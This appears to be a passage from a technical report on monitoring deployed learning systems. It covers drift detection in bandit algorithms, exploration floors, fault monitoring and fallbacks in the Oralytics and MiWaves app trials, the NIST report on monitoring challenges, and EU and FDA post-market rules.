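This is useful evidence from a real product, but the test was easier than live monitoring. The researchers built each stream by drawing notes at random from the two periods, which removed any slow trend within a period and made the change abrupt. They checked the false-alarm rate on unchanged streams of reviews and bird pictures, so the rate for clinical notes is an extrapolation. The question-based monitor cost about $14 in model calls for a typical stream of 250 notes.

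Many of the clinicians said the update had improved the drafts. The monitors had correctly detected a change, but an operator who treated every alarm as a sign of harm might have switched back to the worse version.

### When the system's own choices look like drift

The scribe, not the patients, caused the change in the clinical notes. A bandit algorithm also constantly changes the data it collects, because it keeps revising how often it plays each arm.

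Suppose the click rates of messages A and B stay at 50% and 30%. On Monday the site shows A to 90% of its visitors and B to the rest. On Tuesday it explores more and shows each message to half. The overall click rate falls from 48% to 40%, and a monitor that tracks this rate would report a decline, although visitors respond to both messages as before.

Monitoring each message separately avoids this error but not a related one. Suppose half of the visitors use phones and click on A 70% of the time, while the other half use computers and click on it 30% of the time. If the site shows A to a random sample of visitors, A's click rate is 50%. If the site learns to show A to 90% of phone users and only 10% of computer users, A's click rate rises to 66%, even though no visitor's behaviour has changed.

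The operators can tell such cases from real drift if the system logs the probability with which it made each choice. They pick a fixed reference policy, such as an even split, and multiply each outcome by

(probability under the reference policy) / (probability that the system logged).

For the first example, with 1,000 visitors a day, the calculation is:

| | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Raw click rate | Estimated rate under an even split |
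|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 90% see A | 450 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 48% | (450 × 0.5/0.9 + 30 × 0.5/0.1) / 1,000 = 40% |
| Tuesday, 50% see A | 250 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 40% | (250 + 150) / 1,000 = 40% |

In the example with phones and computers, dividing each click on A by the logged probability of showing A to that type of visitor brings A's rate back to 50%. Fiez and colleagues used the same weighting to compare messages, while here it is used for a comparison over time. The weighted estimate doesn't change, so the fall in the raw rate came from the system's policy. If A's true click rate had dropped to 0.4 on Tuesday, the estimate would have fallen to 35%.

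Logged probabilities can't always show whether the system itself caused a change. If visitors tire of A because the system has shown it so often, their behaviour really has changed, and the weighted estimate will fall even though the system caused the decline. The log also doesn't help when the model itself changes, as with the scribe. Operators then need a record of the date and version of each update, but Zhou and colleagues note that vendors often don't announce updates.

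The extra noise from weighting also affects this comparison. The standard error is about 2.7 percentage points for Monday's estimate and 1.5 for Tuesday's, so a true fall of five points from one day to the next could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

### Too few outcomes from rejected options

The betting test in the previous section needed about 67 outcomes to detect an error rate rising from 10% to 20%. On a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, an action with 99% of the traffic produces 67 outcomes in about an hour and 40 minutes. An action with 1% of the traffic takes almost a week to produce the same number.

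An algorithm with a logarithmic regret guarantee plays a rejected option even less than 1% of the time. In the earlier run of a million visitors, UCB showed message B only about 35 times in the second half, so a test that needed 67 new showings could not finish before the run ended. Huang and colleagues explain more generally that a good detector needs a number of observations proportional to log T, and UCB plays a poor arm only about that many times in the whole run. Without extra plays, the detection delay can therefore be a fixed fraction of the run, however long the run is.

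One response is to test only the option that has plenty of data. The method in *Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test-Based Actively-Adaptive Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandits* (Ghatak, Mohanty and Rahman, 2021) compares the latest rewards of the currently leading option with its earlier ones and restarts Thompson sampling if they differ too much. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, the paper's formula requires about 13 new observations when the mean shifts by one standard deviation and about 47 when it shifts by half a standard deviation. Both numbers are too low, because the formula ignores chance variation in the new observations.

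The method had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling in a simulation of computing tasks sent to servers, and earned more on historical share prices. But its analysis assumes that both arms change at the same time, so a change always shows up in the leading arm. If A is leading and only B improves, the test misses the change because it checks only A's rewards. The KS test also reacts to changes in the spread of rewards. That would be useful to an investor who cares about risk, but it would make a website that cares only about average clicks restart unnecessarily.

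### What an exploration floor costs and buys

An exploration floor collects data on rejected options but loses some reward. Suppose 1,000 visitors come each day, option A's click rate is 15%, and option B's is 10% but will later rise to 20%. The same betting test needs about 67 showings of B to detect that rise, if a new bet starts right after the change.

| Share of visitors who see B | Clicks lost per year while B is worse | Time to collect 67 showings | Clicks lost in that time, after B has improved |
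|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 67 days | about 3,350 |
| 1% | 183 | 6.7 days | about 330 |
| 5% | 913 | 1.3 days | about 64 |
| 10% | 1,825 | 16 hours | about 30 |

With a floor of 1%, the site loses about 0.3% of the roughly 55,000 clicks it gets in a year. The delay is two months shorter than with a floor of 0.1%. Raising the floor from 1% to 10% loses another 1,640 clicks a year and shortens the delay by only six days.

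The best floor depends on how often rejected options improve. In this example, a wrong showing costs the same before and after the change, so the total loss is smallest when the floor is about

√( showings needed / visitors between improvements ).

With one improvement a year, that is √(67 / 365,000), or about 1.4%. With one every ten years it is about 0.4%, and if B never improves, the floor loses clicks for no benefit. For a drug that did badly in its first patients, a floor could harm patients rather than lose clicks, so any floor may be unacceptable.

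Huang and colleagues reach the same square root in their regret bound. With K arms, S changes and T rounds, forced exploration and detection delay add about the same regret when the share of forced choices is proportional to √(K S log T / T). Operators seldom know S, so the schedule starts with a low share and raises it after each restart, in proportion to √k in the k-th stretch between restarts. For two messages and a million visitors, ignoring a constant factor, the system would force about 0.5% of its choices at first and about 1% after three restarts. False alarms also trigger restarts, so a detector that gives too many of them increases the regret from exploration for the rest of the run.

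*A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) analyses an exploration rate that falls during quiet periods and returns to its initial value after a reset. This loses less reward when changes are rare, but the time allowed for detecting a change grows with the square root of the length of the quiet period, so a quiet period four times as long roughly doubles it. The paper proves a regret bound of the same order as that of Huang and colleagues.

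### Detectors that restart the algorithm

Once a detector has enough data, it can prevent a large loss of reward. Detectors for bandits often use the generalized likelihood ratio test, which tries every way of splitting an option's record into an earlier and a later part and raises an alarm if the two averages at any split differ by more than chance would explain. Gerogiannis and colleagues use this test in their experiments on detection augmented learning, the method described earlier, which combines a bandit algorithm, a detector and forced exploration.

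In the earlier case, A had been shown 10,000 times when its click rate fell from 0.5 to 0.1, while B's stayed at 0.3. With the threshold from those experiments, and with clicks arriving at the expected rate, the alarm would sound after about 53 more showings of A. The site would lose about 11 clicks before the alarm and about 92 after the restart, while UCB relearned the two click rates. Without a restart, UCB lost about 1,340 clicks over the next 10,000 visitors.

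Gerogiannis and colleagues tested their method on nine kinds of bandit problem, with 50,000 rounds per run and 15 runs for each result. Runs with abrupt changes had about 9, 76 or 660 of them on average, and other runs had gradual drift instead. They report that their method consistently had lower regret than the other methods, including those given information about the drift in advance. The advantage was largest when changes were rare. With 660 changes, the environment stays the same for only about 76 rounds on average, and the detector misses more changes.

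Gradual drift reversed the ranking in some cases. A separate test changed the parameters behind the rewards by a random step every round and compared the detector-based method with WeightUCB, which gives old data less weight. The researchers told WeightUCB how much the environment would vary. With the smallest steps, WeightUCB still had 3.4 times the regret of the detector-based method in one type of problem and 7.3 times in another. As the steps grew, WeightUCB came to have lower regret in two of the three types tested and was within 3–4% of the detector-based method in the third. When steps are small, the environment stays similar for long enough to be worth learning. Large steps make the detector-based method's estimates obsolete before the detector has enough evidence for a restart.

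These experiments are weaker evidence about neglected options than their range suggests. In most of the benchmarks with abrupt changes, each change redrew all the parameters or reshuffled the options' rewards, so the leading option's reward usually changed too, and the detector had plenty of data on that option. Forced exploration cannot have contributed much in many of the runs. For ten monitored options and 50,000 rounds, the published formula puts the second cycle of forced plays about 166,000 rounds after the first, long after the run ends. In problems with a limited number of options, the experimental version also monitored the outcomes of the algorithm's own choices, and most alarms in those problems must have come from that monitoring. A separate test is needed for the hardest case, in which one rejected option improves and everything else stays the same.

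An algorithm can also have low regret and still restart needlessly often. In the example with A and B, a needless restart loses about 92 clicks over the next 10,000 visitors, as many as showing the wrong message to 460 people. Missing a real change for 5,000 visitors loses 1,000 clicks. A designer who wants low regret will therefore accept a sensitive detector. Gerogiannis and colleagues set the nominal false-alarm probability for each monitored record at 1/√T, or about 0.45%, although their theorem requires it to be below 1/T, or 0.002%. With 100 monitored records, the nominal probabilities add up to about 45%.

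Missed changes matter more because they can interfere with later detections. A detector that misses a change, or detects it too late, may not have enough fresh data when the next one comes. Huang and colleagues rule this out in their proof by requiring changes to be at least on the order of √(T log T) rounds apart, where T is the total number of rounds. For a million rounds, that is about 3,700, ignoring constant factors. In their simulations, the detectors tended to catch later changes even when changes came closer together and some were missed.

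## Short-term and long-term monitoring in deployed systems

Deployed learning systems can fail for reasons other than drift. Servers crash and databases lose records, and either can stop the system from learning or spoil the data that a drift alarm needs. Operators therefore have to monitor the software as well as the rewards. A trial of toothbrushing reminders left an unusually detailed record of how one team did this.

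### A trial that learned when to send reminders

Oralytics is a phone app that sends people at risk of dental disease prompts to brush well. Its main trial, with patients of dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani et al., 2024) described the monitoring while the trial was still under way and listed 70 participants. The final number was 79, according to *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024).

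Twice a day, a version of Thompson sampling decided whether to send each participant a prompt one hour before their usual brushing time. The decision depended on the time of day, the person's brushing and number of prompts over the past week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. The reward was a measure of brushing quality in seconds, minus a penalty for prompting someone who had recently received many prompts. The penalty accounted for people tiring of the prompts, a kind of drift the system itself would cause.

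Every Sunday, the algorithm updated its estimates with all the data collected so far. It pooled data from all participants because 140 decisions per person are too few to learn much about one individual from such noisy outcomes. Pooling creates a safety risk because corrupted data from one participant can affect the prompts everyone receives.

The team could not freely repair the algorithm as problems arose. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance, and improvised changes would have made it hard to know which treatment participants had received. Trella and colleagues therefore planned beforehand how the system would respond to failures. They aimed for "algorithm fidelity", meaning that the algorithm should protect participants and keep the data useful for later analysis.

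### Limits, fallbacks and severity levels

The algorithm's probability of sending a prompt had to stay between 0.2 and 0.8. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, explain that the team chose these bounds to give later analyses enough statistical power. The bounds also act as an exploration floor of 20% for both options. Over 140 decisions, a participant could expect at least 28 prompts and at least 28 occasions without one. When analysts weight each outcome by the inverse of its probability, no outcome counts more than five times, whereas a website with a 1% floor would have to count some clicks 100 times. The drawback is that the algorithm keeps sending prompts a fifth of the time even when they clearly don't help, which is tolerable for a reminder to brush but might not be for a drug.

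Staff also checked for people getting too many or too few prompts by flagging anyone who had received a prompt at all 14 decision times of the past week, or at none of them. If the chance of a prompt is 50% each time, this happens by luck in about one week in 8,200. If the chance is 80%, the upper bound, 14 prompts in a row occur in about one week in 23, so a flag would not prove that the algorithm had malfunctioned.

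In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare Oralytics with MiWaves, a trial of an app for reducing cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. MiWaves enrolled 122 participants for 30 days each. It had tighter limits than Oralytics and flagged anyone who received prompts at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of a week's decision times. Even if a coin toss had made every decision, about six of the roughly 490 participant-weeks would have crossed one of these limits. Trella and colleagues report that no such issue came up in either trial. Perhaps staff did not count chance crossings as issues. Operators who set such limits should still work out beforehand how often chance alone will lead to a crossing.

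When part of the system failed, Oralytics used one of three fallbacks.

- If a phone could not get a new schedule of prompts, it followed the last one it had received. The system sent each phone a 70-day schedule every morning. It used current data for the first day and partly outdated data for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, each decision had a 50% chance of a prompt.
- If the system could not work out a schedule, it gave every decision a 50% chance of a prompt.
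- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but left them out of the weekly update.

Analysts can still use the data from days when a fallback was running, because they know it showed each message with 50% probability. A fallback also has to respect the current constraints. On the website from the earlier examples, showing each message to half of the visitors is acceptable while message A is capped at 60% of them, but not once the cap drops to 30%.

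Trella and colleagues sort problems into three levels of severity. Red problems harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, for example when someone gets far too many prompts or the database stops saving results. They need immediate attention. Yellow problems keep the algorithm from learning or personalising its choices, for example when sensor data don't arrive. They are less urgent because a fallback is already running. Green problems need only a written record, so that analysts can account for them later.

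That record matters because a weighted analysis relies on the logged probabilities. If the log still showed a prompt probability of 0.8 for a day on which the fallback used 0.5, the analysis would count each outcome without a prompt five times instead of twice.

### The faults that monitoring found

As more people joined the trial, the algorithm's software requested their app data more often, until it exceeded the central controller's limit on requests per minute. The controller then sent back empty replies, which the software could not read. An automatic check detected the problem and emailed the engineers, who found a more efficient way to request the data.

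Staff found another fault when a dashboard showed that only a few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the controller had not waited long enough for all the schedules to arrive and had sent some participants blank ones. Engineers fixed this on the next business day. A stored schedule doesn't help once a blank one has replaced it, so the trial still needed people to check which prompts the phones were going to deliver.

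Trella and colleagues also published a log of the faults that affected the algorithm's own software.

| Fault | Days affected | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm unavailable, on two occasions | 4 | 23 and 24 | Last schedule stored on the phone |
| App data missing or unreadable, on two occasions | 8 | 1 each time | Data left out of the update |
| Internal database unreadable, on three occasions | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | 50% chance of a prompt |

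These faults affected 109 participant-days, about 2% of the trial. The two outages account for 94 of those days. Only about 25 people were in the trial at a time, and each outage affected nearly all of them.

A more damaging fault does not appear in the log. An engineering problem caused the system to save seven participants' data incorrectly, so the team had to exclude them from its analysis. The exclusion removed 9% of the participants and 490 participant-days, more than four times the total for all the logged faults combined. The team defines damage to the scientific value of the data as a red problem. The checks either missed this fault or did not cover the part of the system where it happened.

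MiWaves had similar problems. Its cloud computer twice ran short of memory, which crashed the algorithm and its database. The team added memory and an automatic warning, and when the warning later went off, they added more memory. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody passed the change on to the algorithm, and the system gave one participant the decision meant for another. The team classed this error as yellow, although the same error in a drug trial would surely be classed as red.

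Other research groups have had similar problems. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes difficulties in LowSalt4Life 2, a trial that used a learning algorithm to time reminders from an app for reducing salt intake.

### Why the same checks would miss drift

Every fault above concerns software or data handling, so the two trials are good evidence that monitoring can catch failures and that fallbacks can keep a system running through them, but they provide no evidence that monitoring catches drift.

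If people had stopped responding to prompts halfway through the Oralytics trial, the checks would not have raised an alarm. The data would still have arrived in the right format, and the probabilities would have stayed between 0.2 and 0.8.

The algorithm would have adapted slowly, because its weekly update gave old data the same weight as new. If prompts had worked for 20 weeks and then stopped working, an average over the whole record would still have shown half of the original effect 20 weeks later, when the trial was nearly over. The algorithm's data also did not include how long each person had been in the trial, so if prompts lost their effect after a person's first month, it could not learn this directly.

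A dedicated drift alarm would also have been slow. Software faults can show up within minutes, but a change in a treatment's effect may take months to detect in a trial of this size. With 25 participants, the trial produced about 350 decisions a week. If a prompt improves brushing by a tenth of a standard deviation and half of the decisions result in a prompt, an analyst would need about 3,100 decisions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the effect from zero. That is about nine weeks of data from everyone in the trial. A single participant would produce only 140 decisions in all.

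### What the trial found, and its successor

After the trial, Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had learned anything real. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no benefit in that situation, and compared the simulated estimates with those from the actual trial.

The algorithm appears to have learned that prompts helped in the evening when someone had brushed poorly, had received few prompts in the past week and had not opened the app the day before. It also appears to have learned that prompts did not help in the morning when someone was already brushing well, had received several prompts and was using the app. In a third situation, the estimated benefit rose over the trial, but the simulations in which prompts had no benefit produced similar curves. An operator watching a dashboard could easily have mistaken that rise for learning.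 The evidence for the first two situations is also inconclusive, because it comes from a visual comparison and one or two of the 16 situations might stand out by chance.

We can't tell from this analysis whether Oralytics as a whole improves brushing, because every participant had the app. A larger trial is meant to answer that question by comparing the app's coaching with ordinary instruction. It will recruit 230 adults at three dental clinics in California, according to the trial listing on Veeva. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* gives a start date of January 2026 and a completion date of September 2027. Everyone will use an electric toothbrush and an app that records their brushing, but only one group will receive coaching.

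As in the Amazon tests, outside changes should affect both groups. However, measuring how much the learning algorithm contributes would require a third group, with prompts sent at random.

### What practitioners find difficult

Oralytics and MiWaves were small trials run by researchers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) has a broader scope. It combines a review of 87 papers with comments from three workshops held in 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). About 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies took part. The report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, focuses on generative AI, but most of the difficulties it describes also apply to other learning systems.

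Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether its infrastructure provides consistent service
- human factors, such as how people use the system and whether they can understand it
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and standards
- large-scale impacts on society

The faults in Oralytics and MiWaves were mostly operational, while drift in rewards belongs under functionality. Operations and compliance received less attention than other categories in both the workshops and the papers. The field may be neglecting them, or software engineers may already have good tools for keeping servers running.

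Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model stale. One also asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring. Adaptive systems have this problem because their own choices change the data being monitored.

A second difficulty is that true labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. The alarms designed for late or scarce labels solve only part of this problem.

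Participants also disagreed about what to measure or did not know, and they asked for baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. Operators can check a betting test after every label, but they still have to decide how often to pay for labels and how often to do a full review.

The report documents practitioners' views and does not test any method. A problem that many participants mention is worth studying, but the number of mentions does not show how common the problem is or which remedy works.

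### Short-term practice, from minutes to weeks

The trials and the research on drift alarms suggest five practices for the short term. The evidence for these practices differs in kind, since the trials tested software checks in use, while most of the drift alarms have been evaluated only through proofs and experiments on prepared data.

| Practice | Who proposes it | Failure it catches | Evidence |
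|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on each decision and its data | Trella and colleagues | Malformed data, lost connections, probabilities outside their bounds | Found real data faults in two trials |
| Alarm on loss | Podkopaev and Ramdas; Timans and colleagues | Harmful shifts, once labels arrive | Proofs and experiments |
| Alarm on constraint breaches | Trella and colleagues, for prompts and memory | Too many or too few prompts, overloaded computers | The memory warning went off once in MiWaves |
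| A named person or team to respond | Trella and colleagues | Alarms that nobody acts on | Case reports of quick repairs |
| Fallback | Trella and colleagues | Missing decisions and updates from corrupted data | Used in both trials |

Some constraints allow a simple check, such as whether a computer has enough free memory. Others limit an average or a probability, so a single breach proves little. Suppose an action may use a hospital bed at most half the time, and the true rate rises from 30% to 70%. A betting test could multiply its stake by 1.4 each time the action uses a bed and by 0.6 each time it doesn't. If a new bet starts when the rate rises, the stake takes about 36 decisions to grow 20-fold. The running average might take hundreds of decisions to cross the limit, because earlier slack offsets the later breaches that positive violation would count.

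An alarm is useful only if someone knows how to respond to it. Some participants in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor detected an anomaly. In Oralytics and MiWaves, the alert went to the algorithm's engineers, who investigated, repaired the fault and documented it. But the blank schedules came from a component that those engineers did not control. Trella and colleagues recommend that the teams responsible for different parts of the software agree in advance who will record what.

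More specific checks help engineers respond to faults faster. The Oralytics engineers had little time before launch, so they wrote broad checks and later spent more time tracing each fault to its cause. The MiWaves engineers learned from this and wrote specific checks, which took more work at first but made faults easier to diagnose.

Operators also have to decide whether a drift alarm should switch on the fallback automatically. On the website with 1,000 visitors a day, A has a click rate of 50% and B has 30%. If an alarm is false, switching from A to an even split between A and B loses 100 clicks a day. If A's rate has fallen to 10%, the same switch gains 100 clicks a day. The fallback is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the alarms are real, assuming it runs equally long in both cases. A company with a less reliable alarm would do better to have someone investigate before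 switching. Where a wrong decision could injure someone, it makes sense to switch at once and accept more false alarms.

### Long-term practice, over months

The Amazon tests of Fiez and colleagues showed that a permanent, randomly assigned comparison group can reveal failures that don't show up in the adaptive algorithm's own data. The group can be small. Suppose a website has 1,000 visitors a day and sends 5% of them to a group that sees A and B equally often. If A has a click rate of 15% and B has 10%, the site loses about 456 clicks a year compared with showing everyone A, or 0.8% of the total. If B then improves to 20% while the algorithm keeps showing A, the group's click rate will be 17.5%, compared with the algorithm's 15%. An ordinary significance test needs about 38 days of data to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

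A test of B alone would be faster, because the group shows B to 25 visitors a day and so reaches the 67 showings from the earlier betting example in less than three days. The overall comparison is slower, but it can reveal that the algorithm is doing badly even if nobody anticipated the reason.

Retesting rejected options catches improvements that the algorithm would otherwise miss. Huang and colleagues, like other researchers who combine bandits with change detectors, propose forced exploration for this purpose, and the evidence comes from proofs and simulations. The 20% bound in Oralytics has the same effect, although the team chose it for another reason. The timing of exploration matters as well as the amount. A site could show B to ten visitors a day, or save those showings for one large test each quarter. With the quarterly test, an improvement in B would go undetected for an average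 of six weeks before the test began. The test would also sample only one part of the quarter, which may be unusual.

Trella and colleagues recommend storing everything needed to reconstruct the algorithm's decisions. For Oralytics this included:

- the situation, decision and reward each time
- the probability of each decision
- the starting values of the random number generators
- every code change and version of the algorithm
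- the raw sensor data used to calculate the reward

Raw data matter because the trial's main analysis concerns brushing quality, while the algorithm's reward also included the penalty for too many prompts. A team that kept only the reward might be unable to recover the outcome it wanted to study. Stored probabilities let a team separate a change in the system's choices from a change in people's behaviour. The later study of whether Oralytics had learned anything is direct evidence that such records are useful, and the trial lost seven participants when data failed to save. However, detailed records can conflict with privacy, and Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to balance the two.

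Scheduled revalidation means testing the system again at fixed intervals against a fixed standard. Participants in the NIST workshops called for performance baselines and long-term tracking, but there is little evidence for any particular schedule. Revalidation should catch slow decline that short-term alarms miss. Suppose a model's error rate starts at 10% and rises by half a percentage point a month. An operator who acts only when the rate rises by more than two points from one month to the next will never act, even though the rate reaches 22% after two years. Comparing each month with the original 10% would reveal the problem in the fifth month.

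A simple calculation can help to choose the interval. If harmful changes come at random and only a review detects them, an average change goes unnoticed for half an interval. The total cost is then smallest when the interval in days is

√( 2 × cost of a review / (changes per day × loss per day while a change goes unnoticed) ).

If a review costs $5,000, a harmful change comes once a year on average, and each day of delay in detecting it costs $200, the best interval between reviews is about 135 days. At that interval, reviews and delays each cost about $13,500 a year. If reviews cost four times as much, they should happen half as often. The formula assumes that a review always detects the change. Operators may have to guess its inputs, but using the formula makes those guesses explicit.

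The constraints themselves also need review. Workshop participants said it was difficult to keep up with changing policies. In the Oralytics trial, the limit on requests stayed the same while the number of participants grew. In the MiWaves trial, the algorithm and its database outgrew the computer's memory. The Oralytics engineers knew that about five people would join every two weeks and stay for ten weeks, so they could have tested the software with 25 simulated participants before the trial began. For a system in permanent use, a similar review would compare expected growth with each technical limit and check that budgets, legal limits and the fallback are still appropriate.

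### Legal duties

Some of these practices are becoming legal obligations. Once the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act take effect, Article 72 will require providers of such systems, including those used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to operate a documented post-market monitoring system. Providers will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act, with effort proportionate to the technology and its risks. Article 72 does not prescribe a statistical test, a maximum false-alarm rate or a schedule, so providers could comply using methods that differ greatly in how well they detect drift.

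The Act also has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, the feedback problem that arises when an algorithm chooses its own data. Under Article 43, changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

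The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lets the manufacturer make the changes described in the plan without a new application. For devices that use AI, the FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

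Like the prespecified fallbacks in Oralytics, a change control plan lets a system adapt without improvised decisions. But the plan covers changes to the device, and a diagnostic program whose code never changes can still become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating an older population. The manufacturer needs outcome data from the hospital to detect this drift.
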